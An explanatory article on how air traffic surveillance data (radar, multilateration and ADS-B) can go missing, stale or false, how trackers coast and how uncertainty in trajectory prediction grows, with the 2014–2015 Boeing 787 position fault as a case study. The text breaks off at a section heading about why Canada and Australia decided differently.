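# Loss of ADS-B and other surveillance data in air traffic control, and how trajectory prediction should degrade

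## How controllers know where an aircraft is and where it is going

Air traffic controllers use surveillance, the continuous measurement of aircraft positions, to keep aircraft safely apart. Software called a tracker combines measurements from sensors into a track, a single estimate of an aircraft's position and velocity, which the controller sees as a labelled symbol moving across a screen. Programs called trajectory predictors use the same tracks to forecast an aircraft's path from seconds to hours ahead. For decades nearly all the measurements came from radar, but a growing share now comes from Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which the aircraft determines its own position, usually by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it by radio. If an aircraft's reports stop or become false, the tracker and the predictor can keep producing positions for it that may look normal.

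With surveillance, controllers can use a horizontal separation of 3 or 5 nautical miles, according to SKYbrary's article *Surveillance*. Without it, they use procedural separation, which relies on pilots' radio reports of time, route and level. The gap may then be 10 minutes of flying, or 80 nautical miles at 480 knots, an ordinary cruising speed for an airliner. An aircraft that drops out of surveillance therefore needs far more space, and other aircraft are probably already in it.

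### Four ways to measure a position

Primary radar sends out a radio pulse and receives the echo from the aircraft's body. The echo's delay gives the distance, and the antenna's direction gives the bearing. Primary radar needs no working equipment on the aircraft, so it can detect one whose electronics have all failed, but the echo carries no identity or reported altitude.

Secondary radar sends an interrogation, and the aircraft's transponder, a radio unit, replies with an identity code and an altitude. The ground station gets distance from the delay in the reply and bearing from the direction the antenna is facing. Both kinds of radar update once per turn of the antenna, which SKYbrary puts at about 10 seconds for a typical en-route radar and 5 to 6 seconds near an aerodrome. *Preliminary Assessment of Surveillance Alternatives for Upper Class E Traffic Management (ETM)* (Eftekari, 2019)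 gives intervals of 4.8 to 12 seconds for the United States. Radar loses accuracy with distance because the same error in angle covers more ground further out. Eftekari gives an error of 0.14 degrees at the 95 percent level for secondary radar, which is about 0.24 nautical miles (444 metres) at a range of 100 nautical miles.

Multilateration locates an aircraft without a rotating antenna, by comparing the times at which several ground receivers pick up the same transponder signal. If the signal reaches receiver 1 at time t₁ and receiver 2 at time t₂, the aircraft's distances from the two receivers differ by c(t₁ − t₂), where c is the speed of light. The points that satisfy this lie on a hyperboloid, a curved surface, and the aircraft is where the surfaces from several pairs of receivers cross. The signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so the receivers' clocks must agree very closely.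 The US systems that Eftekari describes take their time from GPS, so a loss of GPS can disrupt them. They typically update every 1 to 2 seconds around airports and every 6 to 12 seconds en route. Accuracy is best when the aircraft is in the middle of the array and falls when all the receivers are to one side of it.

With ADS-B, an aircraft computes its own position with its navigation equipment and broadcasts it to any receiver in range, so the ground takes no measurement. The US equipment rule, eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, requires an airborne aircraft to send its position and velocity at least once a second. The broadcast also includes two altitudes (one from air pressure, one geometric), the aircraft's identity, any emergency status and a set of quality indicators. Equipment on 1090 MHz, the frequency airliners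 use, transmits position twice a second, though Eftekari notes that interference on this shared frequency lowers the achieved rate in busy airspace.

Even when ADS-B is working normally, a reported position can be partly predicted. Up to 2.0 seconds may pass between measurement and transmission, and the equipment must compensate for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds by extrapolating the position to the time of transmission. An aircraft flying at 480 knots travels about 150 metres in 0.6 seconds.

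### What "dependent" means

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2015) explains that ADS-B is automatic because it needs no interrogation, and dependent because it relies on position sources and transmitters on board the aircraft. Both the positioning equipment and the transmitting equipment must therefore work. *ADS-B System Failure Modes and Models* (Syd Ali, Ochieng and colleagues, 2014) includes failures of the navigation system and of the communication link among the failure modes of ADS-B, along with human and environmental causes.

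The larger difficulty is that three of the four sensor types depend on the same unit on most airliners. The ADS-B transmitter is part of the transponder, which also answers secondary radar and supplies the signals for multilateration. The FAA tells installers that the flight manual must cover what happens when a pilot switches ADS-B off, because on some installations this also disables the transponder or the airborne collision-avoidance system. All three types of surveillance can therefore be lost at once, and SKYbrary warns that the track then disappears if the country has no primary radar.

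Secondary radar, multilateration and ADS-B all get pressure altitude from the aircraft's own air-data system. A controller who sees the same altitude from all three therefore has only one independent measurement.

| What fails | Primary radar | Secondary radar | Multilateration | ADS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's transponder | Still works | Stops | Stops | Usually stops |
| The aircraft's satellite receiver | Still works | Still works | Still works | Loses position; altitude may continue |
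| Satellite signals over a whole area | Still works | Still works | At risk if its clocks use GPS | Loses position; altitude may continue |
| The aircraft's pressure altitude is wrong | Gives no reported altitude | Wrong altitude | Wrong altitude | Wrong altitude |

Feeds with different labels in the ground system can share a source. Sydney's single wide-area multilateration system has three outputs, according to *Update on ATC Surveillance Activities in Australia* (2024), a paper that Australia presented to a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. They are multilateration data for monitoring parallel runways, a "pseudo" radar feed for the approach service and an ADS-B feed for the en-route service. All three need the aircraft's transponder, so they are not independent sources.

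### What the quality indicators cover

Each ADS-B aircraft broadcasts five values that describe its data. The definitions below follow Transport Canada's *Certification of Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2024). The Canadian and US rules set the same minimum values.

| Indicator | What it describes | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|
| NACp, Navigation Accuracy Category for Position | Horizontal position error, at 95 percent certainty | 8: under 92.6 m |
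| NACv, Navigation Accuracy Category for Velocity | Horizontal velocity error, at 95 percent certainty | 1: under 10 m/s |
| NIC, Navigation Integrity Category | Radius of a containment circle around the reported position | 7: under 370.4 m |
| SIL, Source Integrity Level | Probability that the position error exceeds the NIC radius without an alert, if the avionics have no fault | 3: at most 10⁻⁷ per hour or per sample |
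| SDA, System Design Assurance | Probability that an undetected fault makes the aircraft send false or misleading information | 2: at most 10⁻⁵ per hour |

NACp and NIC are easy to confuse. NACp describes ordinary error by giving a bound that 95 in 100 reports should fall within. NIC and SIL together describe the rare large error, which is the one that matters for a controller's separation of aircraft.

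None of the five is an independent check. Transport Canada defines the position source as the equipment that supplies both the position and its accuracy and integrity values, so a faulty receiver can send a wrong position with values that rate it as good. SIL excludes equipment faults by definition. SDA covers them, but it describes how well the manufacturer designed the system, not whether a particular unit is working properly now. A predictor that accepts any report with a SIL of 3 is guarded against unannounced excursions in fault-free equipment but not against undetected equipment faults, which the rules allow a hundred times as often per hour.

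The indicators can also lag. Under the US rule, an aircraft has 12 seconds to broadcast a change in NIC, during which it covers 1.6 nautical miles at 480 knots, and 10 seconds to broadcast a change in the others. There is no accuracy value for the vertical rate, which matters to any program that forecasts a climb or descent.

### From reports to a track, and from a track to a forecast

A tracker works in a repeating cycle. It first moves the last estimate forward in time:

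predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time.

It then looks for a new report close enough to the prediction to belong to the same aircraft, and corrects the estimate:

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position).

K is a weight between 0 and 1, nearer 1 when the sensor is accurate and nearer 0 when the prediction is more reliable. The tracker corrects velocity in a similar way. Radar measures only position, so a radar tracker must infer velocity from successive positions. In a turn, the inferred velocity trails the real one, an effect Eftekari calls radar lag. If no report arrives, the tracker can run the prediction step alone for a while, which is known as coasting.

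A multi-sensor tracker can also refresh the screen more often than any of its sensors report. This helps controllers, but it means that smooth motion on the display doesn't show that the data are fresh. Some systems compare sources before relying on them. In the United States, according to Eftekari, ADS-B data enter the controllers' automation only after being compared with radar or signal arrival times.

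Several functions use these tracks to look ahead over different time spans. Short-term conflict alert warns that two aircraft may lose separation within about two minutes, mostly by extending their present motion in a straight line. Medium-term conflict detection typically looks up to about 20 minutes ahead, so it needs the flight plan and the controller's clearances as well as the track. Tactical tools cover the few minutes between these two ranges. Conformance monitoring has little or no look-ahead of its own. It compares the measured position with the cleared or predicted path and flags deviations, so it is useful only while the position is actually measured. Traffic-flow forecasts estimate how many aircraft will enter a sector or reach an airport over the coming hours, using flight plans before departure and tracks afterwards.

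Errors in a predictor's inputs matter more the further ahead it looks. Suppose it used a velocity that only just met the US minimum for accuracy, with an error of 10 metres per second. After two minutes, the predicted position would be off by 1.2 kilometres (0.65 nautical miles). After 20 minutes, it would be off by 12 kilometres (about 6.5 nautical miles), which is more than the en-route separation standard. Most aircraft provide more accurate velocities than this, but the prediction error grows in the same way if an aircraft changes its velocity after the measurement.

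Trajectory predictors fall into two broad families, physics-based and learned. A physics-based predictor computes the path from equations of motion, commonly an energy balance such as (T − D)V = mg(dh/dt) + mV(dV/dt), where T is thrust, D drag, V airspeed, m mass, g gravitational acceleration and h height. It also uses a wind forecast and the planned route. Its weak point is its inputs, because ground software seldom has the aircraft's actual mass or thrust setting and must assume typical values. A learned predictor instead uses a statistical model, fitted to large numbers of recorded flights, to extend the last few minutes of positions into a likely path. It can pick up regularities absent from flight plans, such as a shortcut that controllers usually grant, but the fitting does not guarantee a sensible answer when the input is unlike the recordings. Both kinds start from the latest track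 and, without a built-in check, will produce a path even if that track is wrong.

### Missing, stale, degraded and false data

Data are missing when an expected report does not arrive. In July 2025, some ground vehicles at Auckland airport began to disappear from the controllers' display although their ADS-B units were switched on. ICAO's *Update on Challenges Finding the Cause of Non-Compliant ADS-B Data* (2026), a paper from New Zealand, describes a complete loss of data with no drop in quality beforehand. Monitoring the quality indicators would therefore not have given any warning.

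Data are stale when the last real measurement is older than a set limit. If a long-range radar misses one sweep, an aircraft's position can be 24 seconds old. In that time, an airliner at 480 knots flies 3.2 nautical miles, which is more than the smaller separation standard. The age of each quantity must be tracked separately. After a major GPS outage, a 1090 MHz transmitter continues to send pressure altitude without position, so an aircraft's altitude can be fresh and its position stale even though its messages arrive on time.

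Degraded data include indicators of their poor quality. The New Zealand paper reports that one make of transponder sent NIC, NACp and NACv values of zero, which stand for unknown or very large errors, alongside a SIL of 3. A check of the SIL alone would have accepted these reports. About 78 percent of the 410 units on New Zealand aircraft had sent them at least once. Airways, the national air traffic service, cannot use such reports for surveillance separation, and its system alerts the controller when they appear.

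Data are false when they are wrong and nothing in the message shows it. For example, a navigation fault can make an aircraft report a position miles from its true one, with good quality values. A transmitter on the ground can also broadcast positions for an aircraft that does not exist. SKYbrary assumes that a controller in ADS-B-only airspace would know that a miscalculated position was wrong and would struggle only to find the right one. That seems optimistic, because a sudden jump is easy to notice, but a controller would need another sensor, a pilot's report or a mismatch with the cleared route to detect a slow drift.

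One of these conditions can lead to another. When a report is missing, the previous value becomes stale, and software that keeps presenting that value as current in effect makes it false.

### How far ADS-B has replaced radar by 2026

ADS-B equipment is now widespread on aircraft, but requiring aircraft to transmit does not in itself remove any radars. US rules have required ADS-B in specified airspace since 1 January 2020, according to a Federal Register notice. The European Union has a similar requirement for heavier and faster aircraft flying under instrument rules. Radar is still in use in the United States. The FAA's *ENR 1.6 ATS Surveillance Services and Procedures* publishes separate coverage maps for secondary radar and ADS-B, and Eftekari found that radar covered most of the contiguous states at 18,000 feet in 2019. Canada requires aircraft equipment that can reach receivers on satellites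 as well as on the ground, which extends ADS-B to remote areas outside the range of ground stations.

Much of Asia still relies on radar. ICAO's *Report of the Eleventh Meeting of the Surveillance Implementation Coordination Group (SURICG/11)* (2026) describes the systems in use in March 2026. Japan operated 21 en-route radars and was working towards double coverage by secondary radar. Singapore had three radar sites, each with primary and secondary antennas, and used ADS-B to reduce the spacing between aircraft on selected routes. Thailand had 12 secondary radars and had added seven ADS-B stations to its control system since September 2024.

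Much of Australia's interior has ADS-B coverage but no radar to back it up. When the country completed its national network of 28 ADS-B sites in December 2009, FlightGlobal reported that separation above about 30,000 feet could fall from 30 nautical miles to 5, and that the continent had radar-like coverage for the first time. By 2024 there were more than 50 installations, and ADS-B was the preferred choice for new coverage. Radars remain where traffic is dense, with primary radars at major aerodromes and secondary radars on the busy routes, according to *Surveillance network and equipment* from CASA, the Australian regulator.

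New Zealand has gone furthest of these countries in adopting ADS-B. It has been the country's main surveillance source since the end of 2022, with 27 ground sites covering all controlled airspace, according to ICAO's *Update on New Zealand Surveillance Status* (2026). Four secondary radars and a multilateration system serve as backup, and two primary radars cover places that need them. The main jet routes between Auckland, Wellington and Christchurch are the only places where national rules require a backup that does not use satellite navigation. The new radar at Christchurch, in service since November 2025, provides secondary data that supports 3- and 5-mile separation. At first controllers could use its primary data only for awareness, but Airways planned a software update for the second quarter of 2026 that would let them keep separating an already identified aircraft if its transponder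 failed.

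## What a tracker does when reports stop

When an expected report does not arrive, a tracker cannot distinguish a single message blocked by interference from a failed transponder, so it coasts while waiting for the next report. *Impact on ATC from a loss of aircraft transponder function* (2019), a safety study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes the coasting logic it considers typical of European control centres. The study covers one aircraft that loses all its transponder signals while receiving a surveillance service but can still talk to the controller. It excludes aircraft that depart with a broken transponder and pilots who switch theirs off deliberately.

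### From missed update to lost track

A controller's display refreshes in cycles. If a cycle passes without a new position, the system shows an extrapolated one and marks the aircraft with a coasting symbol. If several more cycles pass without one, the system drops the track from the screen. Some systems instead leave the last position on the screen as a frozen symbol until the controller acknowledges it.

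Coasting normally lasts for three consecutive missed updates, or 15 to 30 seconds, according to SKYbrary's article *Lost Track Tool*. In the article's example, an X marks the aircraft during this time to show that no sensor is supplying its position. At the fourth miss, a red marker and label appear where the system lost the track, and a separate window lists the coordinates and the transponder code. These details also help search and rescue teams if the aircraft has crashed or made a forced landing.

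The table shows this pattern for three update intervals. The last column gives the distance an aircraft flies at 450 knots between its last report and the red marker.

| Update interval | First coasted position | Third coasted position | Lost-track marker | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5 s | 15 s | 20 s | 2.5 NM |
| 8 s | 8 s | 24 s | 32 s | 4.0 NM |
| 10 s | 10 s | 30 s | 40 s | 5.0 NM |

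The sequence is different where primary radar also covers the airspace, which the study assumes only for the busiest terminal areas. After the coasting period, the system removes the transponder-based position and the pressure altitude, but the track continues on primary echoes and keeps the identity already attached to it. The controller can continue to use normal horizontal separation if the local safety case allows it.

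The missing altitude still weakens the automatic warnings. *Surveillance infrastructure* (2016), an article in EUROCONTROL's warning-systems newsletter NETALERT, explains that conflict alert software treats an aircraft seen only by primary radar as if it were at every flight level. The software therefore raises alerts against traffic far above or below the aircraft.

### Why one missed update is not enough

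Isolated misses are normal in surveillance. ICAO's *Guidance Material on Reporting Probability of ADS-B Update* (2008) describes probability of detection, the likelihood that a radar detects a given target, as a common measure of radar performance. Even for a good radar, this probability is below 100 percent.

Suppose that a control centre tracks 100 aircraft, expects an update from each every 8 seconds and misses 3 percent of the updates at random. It would miss about 1,350 of 45,000 updates an hour, too many for a warning at each miss to be useful. Two consecutive misses would occur about 40 times an hour, three about once an hour and four about once in 28 hours. Waiting one more cycle before warning removes about 97 percent of the remaining false alarms but delays every real warning by 8 seconds.

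Real misses are less random than this calculation assumes. Terrain can hide a low aircraft for several cycles, and a banked aircraft can block the path between its own antenna and the receiver. Long runs of misses are therefore more common than calculated, and some happen during turns, when straight-line extrapolation is least accurate.

ADS-B could support a faster decision because aircraft transmit their positions about every half second. *Modelling ADS-B Reception Probability Using OpenSky Data* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra) models the chance of receiving each message using factors including distance and traffic. If a receiver picked up only half the messages, independently of one another, it would miss all 16 in an 8-second interval about once in 65,000 intervals. Eight seconds of silence from a nearby aircraft is therefore much stronger evidence of a failure than one missed radar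 sweep. A tracker that waits for three missed cycles from every type of sensor does not use this difference.

### How uncertainty grows without measurements

Most trackers use some form of Kalman filter, a method that estimates an aircraft's position and velocity and also calculates how uncertain those estimates are. Hiles, Matoušek and colleagues (2025), in *Stone Soup*, give the standard equations. In the prediction step, the filter computes

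x becomes Fx, and P becomes FPFᵀ + Q.

Here x is the list of estimated quantities, such as position and velocity, and P is a matrix of their variances and covariances. The matrix F moves the estimate forward in time, and Fᵀ is its transpose. Q represents movements the model does not predict, such as turns and changes of speed. Only the correction step reduces P, so the position uncertainty grows with every cycle during coasting.

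The growth is easiest to see along one direction. Let the position variance at the last report be σₚ² and the velocity variance σᵥ², and suppose that the two errors are unrelated. After t seconds, the new position equals the old position plus t times the velocity. The product FPFᵀ therefore gives a position variance of

σₚ² + σᵥ²t².

The second term reflects the tracker's imperfect knowledge of the velocity when the reports stopped. Q adds a term for what the aircraft may have done since. A common model treats unknown accelerations as continuous random noise of strength q, which contributes qt³/3. The total is

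position variance = σₚ² + σᵥ²t² + qt³/3.

The square term is larger than the cube term at first, but the cube term overtakes it if the gap is long enough. For example, with an initial position error of 50 metres, an initial velocity error of 5 metres per second and a q of 1 m²/s³, this happens after 75 seconds. The standard deviation of the position, which is the square root of the variance, is 96 metres after 15 seconds, 184 metres after 30 and 406 metres after 60.

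Hiles and colleagues describe the extended Kalman filter as probably the most widely used filter in tracking and navigation, but warn that it tends to underestimate uncertainty when the motion or the measurements are strongly nonlinear. A predictor that takes the covariance P directly from such a tracker may draw an error region that is too small.

### A turn just after the last report

Suppose an aircraft flying at 450 knots sends its last report and immediately starts a turn with 25 degrees of bank. The tracker extrapolates straight ahead. The example ignores wind and the few seconds the aircraft needs to roll into the turn.

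The speed V is 231.5 metres per second. In a level turn, the sideways acceleration is g tan(25°), or 4.57 m/s². The turn radius is

R = V² / (g tan 25°) = 231.5² / 4.57 ≈ 11,720 metres, or 6.3 nautical miles.

The aircraft's direction changes by V/R = 0.01975 radians per second, or about 1.13 degrees. After t seconds it has turned through an angle θ = 0.01975t. It has moved R sin θ forward and R(1 − cos θ) to the side, while the extrapolated track has moved Rθ forward and nowhere to the side. The distance between the two is

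error = R √[(θ − sin θ)² + (1 − cos θ)²].

After 30 seconds, θ is 0.593 radians. The extrapolated position is 0.22 nautical miles too far forward and 1.08 nautical miles too far to the side, for a total error of 1.10 nautical miles.

The last column of the table adds a second aircraft, which flies parallel to the first aircraft's original course at the same speed, 5 nautical miles away on the inside of the turn. The display would show the two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart throughout.

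| Time since last report | Angle turned | Position error | True distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 17° | 0.3 NM | 4.7 NM |
| 30 s | 34° | 1.1 NM | 3.9 NM |
| 60 s | 68° | 4.3 NM | 1.9 NM |

After 15 seconds, the error is a small fraction of a 5-mile separation minimum. After 60 seconds it is most of the minimum, and after about 65 seconds it exceeds 5 miles. Trackers typically coast for 15 to 30 seconds, so they drop the track before the error grows this large, but a predictor that keeps extrapolating after the drop can still reach errors of this size.

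The variance formula underestimates the error in this turn. After 30 seconds, the aircraft is about 2,000 metres to the side of the extrapolated track, nearly 11 times the standard deviation of 184 metres calculated above. A larger q would help only for a time. Random accelerations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation they produce grows with t to the power of 1.5, while a steady turn keeps pushing the aircraft the same way, so its displacement at first grows with t². If an engineer raised q to about 110, two standard deviations would cover the turn at 30 seconds. At 60 seconds, two standard deviations would be only 5.7 kilometres, and the aircraft would be 7.3 kilometres to the side.

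Adding a model of turning flight to the tracker would not solve this problem, because the turn began after the last report and the data contain no sign of it. It is safer to base the limit on the largest turn the aircraft could plausibly make. The approximation ½g tan(25°)t² gives 0.3, 1.1 and 4.4 nautical miles at the three times in the table, close to the exact errors.

If the error region is too small, the tracker may also fail to match new reports to the track when they resume. Hiles and colleagues accept a report only if it is within five standard deviations of the prediction, measured as a Mahalanobis distance. With the illustrative values above and a measurement error of 50 metres, the turning aircraft's first new report would be 4.7 standard deviations away after 15 seconds and 10.7 after 30. The tracker would accept a first report after 15 seconds but reject one after 30, and could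 then start a second track for the same aircraft. Operational systems can also match reports by transponder code or aircraft address, which makes this less likely except with primary radar.

The time limit for deleting a track has to run from the last real measurement. The deletion component used by Hiles and colleagues removes a target once a set time has passed since its last prediction or update. If a system counted predictions in this way, each prediction made while coasting would restart the clock, and the track would never expire.

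### European limits on update intervals and gaps

In Europe, the main numerical standard is the EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC and GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1207/2011* (2020), air traffic services should use separation minima of 5 nautical miles, or 3 in high-density airspace, and their surveillance systems should normally meet the specification.

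The table gives some of the values. The first two rows are requirements that NETALERT lists. The other rows come from the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Technical Specifications for PJ.14-W2-84f TRL6 Surveillance Performance Monitoring* (2022), in which EUROCONTROL and the manufacturer Thales describe software that tests surveillance systems against edition 1.2 of the specification.

| Measure | 5 NM separation | 3 NM separation |
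|---|---|---|
| Longest update interval | 8 s | 5 s |
| Horizontal position error, as a root-mean-square average | 500 m | 300 m |
| Position counts as false if its error exceeds | 2,100 m | 1,690 m |
| Position counts as false if its age exceeds | 10 s | 7 s |
| Pressure altitude passed on from the aircraft counts as false for several measures if its age reaches | 16 s | 16 s |

The 8-second limit comes from an older EUROCONTROL standard for radar, and the specification keeps it for ADS-B and multilateration. Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*, a presentation from New Zealand's Airways on the 2023–24 edition, also gives a recommended value of 6 seconds for 5-mile separation. EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* invited comments on a proposed edition 2.0 until 26 August 2026.

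The software measures continuity in two ways. For the probability of update, it divides each flight into update intervals and calculates

probability of update = intervals with a correct report / all intervals.

It calculates this separately for position, altitude and identity, and calculates the position figure both with and without coasted values. The figure without them is important because a system that counted its own extrapolations as updates could score well while its sensors sent no reports.

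The software calculates the probability of long gaps by dividing the number of update intervals that fall within gaps of more than three intervals by the total number of intervals. With 8-second updates, a long gap lasts more than 24 seconds, which is about when a typical display drops the track. A gap ends only when a report arrives with position, pressure altitude and identity, so altitude messages without positions do not end it.

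By these tests, the coasted position of the turning aircraft would count as false after 10 seconds because of its age, although its error would then be only 0.12 nautical miles. Its error alone would not make it count as false until about 30 seconds. The age limit is therefore more cautious than the error limit, and a live system can apply it without data on the aircraft's true position. The system does need the time of the measurement, which was not available when, in 2014 and 2015, some Boeing 787s broadcast positions they had extrapolated themselves.

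According to Alford, the specification also assumes that every aircraft has fully compliant equipment, and it leaves transponder and GPS failures to each provider's own safety assessment. A surveillance system can therefore meet every requirement in it and still handle a failed transponder badly.

### Whether a coasted track can support separation

In EUROCONTROL's study, coasting alone does not change the service, because it represents only a short loss of surveillance data. The controller stops using surveillance separation once the loss is clear and the track drops. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's document instead leaves the use of coasted positions to local procedures, which may treat them as invalid for separation.

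The US rule is stricter. *Chapter 5. Radar* of the FAA's order for controllers forbids en-route controllers from using coast tracks to separate aircraft. They may still create coast tracks, but *5-13-8. Controller Initiated Coast Tracks*, a paragraph of the same order, normally requires them to use a mode that moves the track along the stored flight plan. They may use a "free" coast track, which has no flight plan, only as a reminder that an aircraft is under their control.

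Following the flight plan can improve the extrapolation. If the turn in the example were part of the stored route, a track in this mode would turn too. But the track would follow the wrong path if the pilot or controller had changed the route and nobody had updated the computer. The track helps controllers remember the aircraft, but it is not evidence of the aircraft's position.

US terminal displays can also warn controllers about poorer surveillance data before they lose the track. *Section 1. General*, from the same chapter, allows controllers to use ADS-B and multilateration targets for all terminal services when the display combines several sensors. In this mode, the label "ISR", for "increased separation required", can appear beside an aircraft when its surveillance data no longer support 3-mile separation. The controller must then change to 5 miles, or to another approved form of separation,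 as soon as practical.

These rules apply to controllers but not to the software that uses the same tracks. The US en-route planning tool, described in the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, predicts conflicts from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and track data. Any predictor of this kind can start a forecast from a coasted position unless its designers prevent it. Alford explains that systems meeting the European specification must supply the information needed to prevent this, which is whether each position is coasted, although showing it to the controller is optional.

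### Detected and undetected loss

EUROCONTROL's study distinguishes notification by the system from detection by the controller. A coasting symbol is a notification. The controller has detected the loss only after noticing the symbol and understanding that the aircraft's surveillance has failed. The severity of a loss depends mainly on whether the controller detects it.

The study uses a European severity scale with a maximum acceptable frequency for each class. These limits cover all of air traffic management, so surveillance failures can account for only part of each.

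| Severity | Effect | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2a | Near collision, avoided only by the geometry of the encounter | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2b | Imminent collision, avoided by collision-avoidance equipment on board | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | Imminent collision, prevented by air traffic control | 10⁻⁴ |
| 4a | Conflict caused by a crew or aircraft, resolved by the controller | 10⁻³ |
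| 4b | Planned conflict, resolved by the controller | 10⁻² |
| 5 | Conflict prevented by earlier planning | None given |

A detected loss mainly adds to the controller's workload. At the second coasting symbol, the controller asks the pilots to check their transponder. By the time the track drops, the pilots may have reported that they cannot repair it. If primary radar is available, the controller continues with the primary track and the workload does not rise further, which puts the loss in class 5.

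Without primary radar, the controller must switch from surveillance separation to the much larger procedural minima. If other aircraft already occupy the nearby levels, a change of level may not be possible, so the controller creates enough lateral space for the aircraft to descend through those levels towards a suitable airport. The study puts this case in class 4 at busy times and class 5 at quiet times.

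This relatively mild result depends on the study's assumption that controllers have practised the change to procedural separation. Without that practice, according to the study, their workload would probably keep rising and aircraft could lose separation, but the analysis doesn't cover that case. The study also found that ICAO's procedures offer very little guidance on how to respond to a complete loss of an aircraft's surveillance.

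The study is also limited by its focus on one aircraft, because a controller who can manage one procedural aircraft among many normal ones may not be able to manage several. On 5 and 10 June 2014, controllers in central Europe lost all or part of the surveillance data for a number of aircraft. NETALERT reports that most losses lasted a few minutes and some up to 20. Investigators found that ground equipment had interrogated the transponders too often, and that two types of transponder had shut down or responded only intermittently. Conflict alerts stopped working for the affected flights, and the authorities had to restrict traffic.

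An undetected loss can reach classes 1 and 2, because the controller may direct another aircraft into the path of one that is no longer on the screen. The study identifies three ways for this to happen:

- The transponder fails and the system shows a warning, but the controller does not notice it.
- The transponder fails and the system does not show a warning.
- The transponder works, but a fault in the ground display removes the track.

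The controller may still discover the loss by remembering the aircraft, checking its flight strip or hearing from its pilots. But SKYbrary's *Impact of transponder failure on safety barriers* explains that a complete transponder failure also prevents TCAS, the aircraft's last-resort collision-avoidance system, from generating alerts. Class 2b, in which TCAS prevents the collision, is then impossible. TCAS still works if the fault is only in the ground display.

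The study does not calculate how often an undetected loss would lead to a collision, but two published figures give a sense of scale. EASA says that a transponder failure rate of up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, or one in 5,000 hours, may typically be acceptable. The target for collisions is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Dividing one by the other gives

10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 5 × 10⁻⁶.

At that failure rate, no more than five transponder failures in a million could end in a collision without exceeding the target, even if the entire target were allotted to surveillance. Some of this protection comes from the fact that most aircraft are not about to meet another. In busy airspace, much of the rest has to come from controllers noticing the loss. EUROCAE (2021), the European standards body for aviation electronics, has since published a method for deriving surveillance requirements for a local environment,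 which could support a fuller calculation.

The study's main recommendation, REQ-1, follows from this dependence on the controller. It requires the procedures and display at each controller's workstation to ensure that the controller detects a notified loss without delay. The study's example is the frozen symbol that stays until the controller confirms it. A note allows the system to coast first, so that a single missed update does not cause a false alarm.

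REQ-1 is harder to meet than a requirement to display a warning, which a system can meet even if nobody looks at the screen. REQ-1 does not specify how quickly a controller must respond or how a provider should measure detection. A confirmation click is weak evidence of detection, because a controller can remove a marker without considering what it means. After an incident near Paris in July 2023, French investigators found that frequent markers for harmless events could lead controllers to delete them out of habit, according to AeroInside's *Albastar B738 near Paris on Jul 21st 2023, radar contact lost*.

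Lost-track tools use filters to limit such nuisance alerts. According to SKYbrary's article, they normally warn only about tracks that the system has matched to a flight, and they recognise ordinary landings. They may also suppress a warning if the loss happens well outside the controller's area. Each filter makes the remaining warnings more credible, but a filter that is too broad can hide a real loss. Designers can test for this by replaying recorded traffic, removing one aircraft's reports at different points, and checking whether the warning appears and how soon controllers act on it.

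## Boeing 787s that broadcast extrapolated positions, 2014–2015

In 2014 and 2015, some Boeing 787s extrapolated their own positions and broadcast the results as ordinary ADS-B reports. When a ground tracker coasts, it can mark the track because it detects a missed report. The 787s' messages arrived on time and indicated high integrity, so ground systems had no missed report to detect, even when one aircraft appeared 38 nautical miles off its route.

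### A position split between two packets

The fault lay between the aircraft's GPS receiver and its transponder. Ladkin (2016), in *Boeing 787 position flaw*, a mailing-list post summarising a presentation from April 2015, traces the path of the data. Runway Girl Network's *Why Boeing 787s are appearing to lose their way* quotes an ICAO working group on what went wrong. Together they give this sequence:

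1. The GPS receiver computed a valid position and sent it to a data concentrator, a unit that passes signals on to the aircraft's network.
2. The network carried the data in packets. Latitude and longitude sometimes travelled in separate packets.
3. The transponder function did not process a position that arrived in two packets.
4. It moved the last accepted position forward at constant heading and velocity, and broadcast the result.
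5. It continued until latitude and longitude again arrived in one packet. The broadcast position then returned to the true one.

Rejecting a split position makes some sense, because combining a latitude with a longitude measured one second later could produce an error of up to about 250 metres at 480 knots. The serious mistake was extrapolating for as long as the packets stayed split, without changing the declared quality.

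An extrapolated position remains correct while the aircraft holds its heading and speed. Suppose the aircraft then follows its route through a turn of angle α, while the broadcast position carries straight on. At speed V, the distance of the broadcast position from the new leg of the route after time t is

d = V t sin α.

The table applies this to an aircraft flying at 480 knots, ignoring wind and the time taken to turn.

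| Turn in the route | Time until 5 NM off route | Time until 38 NM off route |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 7 min | 55 min |
| 10° | 3.6 min | 27 min |
| 30° | 1.3 min | 9.5 min |

Even after a 30-degree turn, the error would take more than nine minutes to reach 38 miles. A ground tracker that received no reports would have dropped the aircraft within about half a minute.

### The events at Gander and in Australia

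On 1 July 2014, controllers at Gander, the Canadian centre responsible for the western North Atlantic, saw a 787 displayed 38 nautical miles off its route. The crew insisted they were on course. The displayed position later jumped back to the route, which supported the crew's account.

Airservices Australia, the national air traffic service, noticed the problem on 29 October 2014. Ladkin's summary treats this as the first observation, although the Gander event was almost four months earlier. By April 2015 the problem was known to have affected 15 flights on 7 aircraft. In every case the aircraft was on its proper track and the crew reported no problem. This would be expected if the fault was downstream of the GPS receiver, because the aircraft could still navigate correctly.

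The total probably understates how often the fault occurred. A controller could easily notice a 787 that seemed to miss a turn, but not one that extrapolated its position along a straight leg for several minutes. If such an aircraft slowed by 20 knots, its displayed position would stay on the route but move a mile further ahead of the real one every three minutes. After 15 minutes the error would equal the 5-mile separation minimum.

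### Why Canada and Australia decided differently

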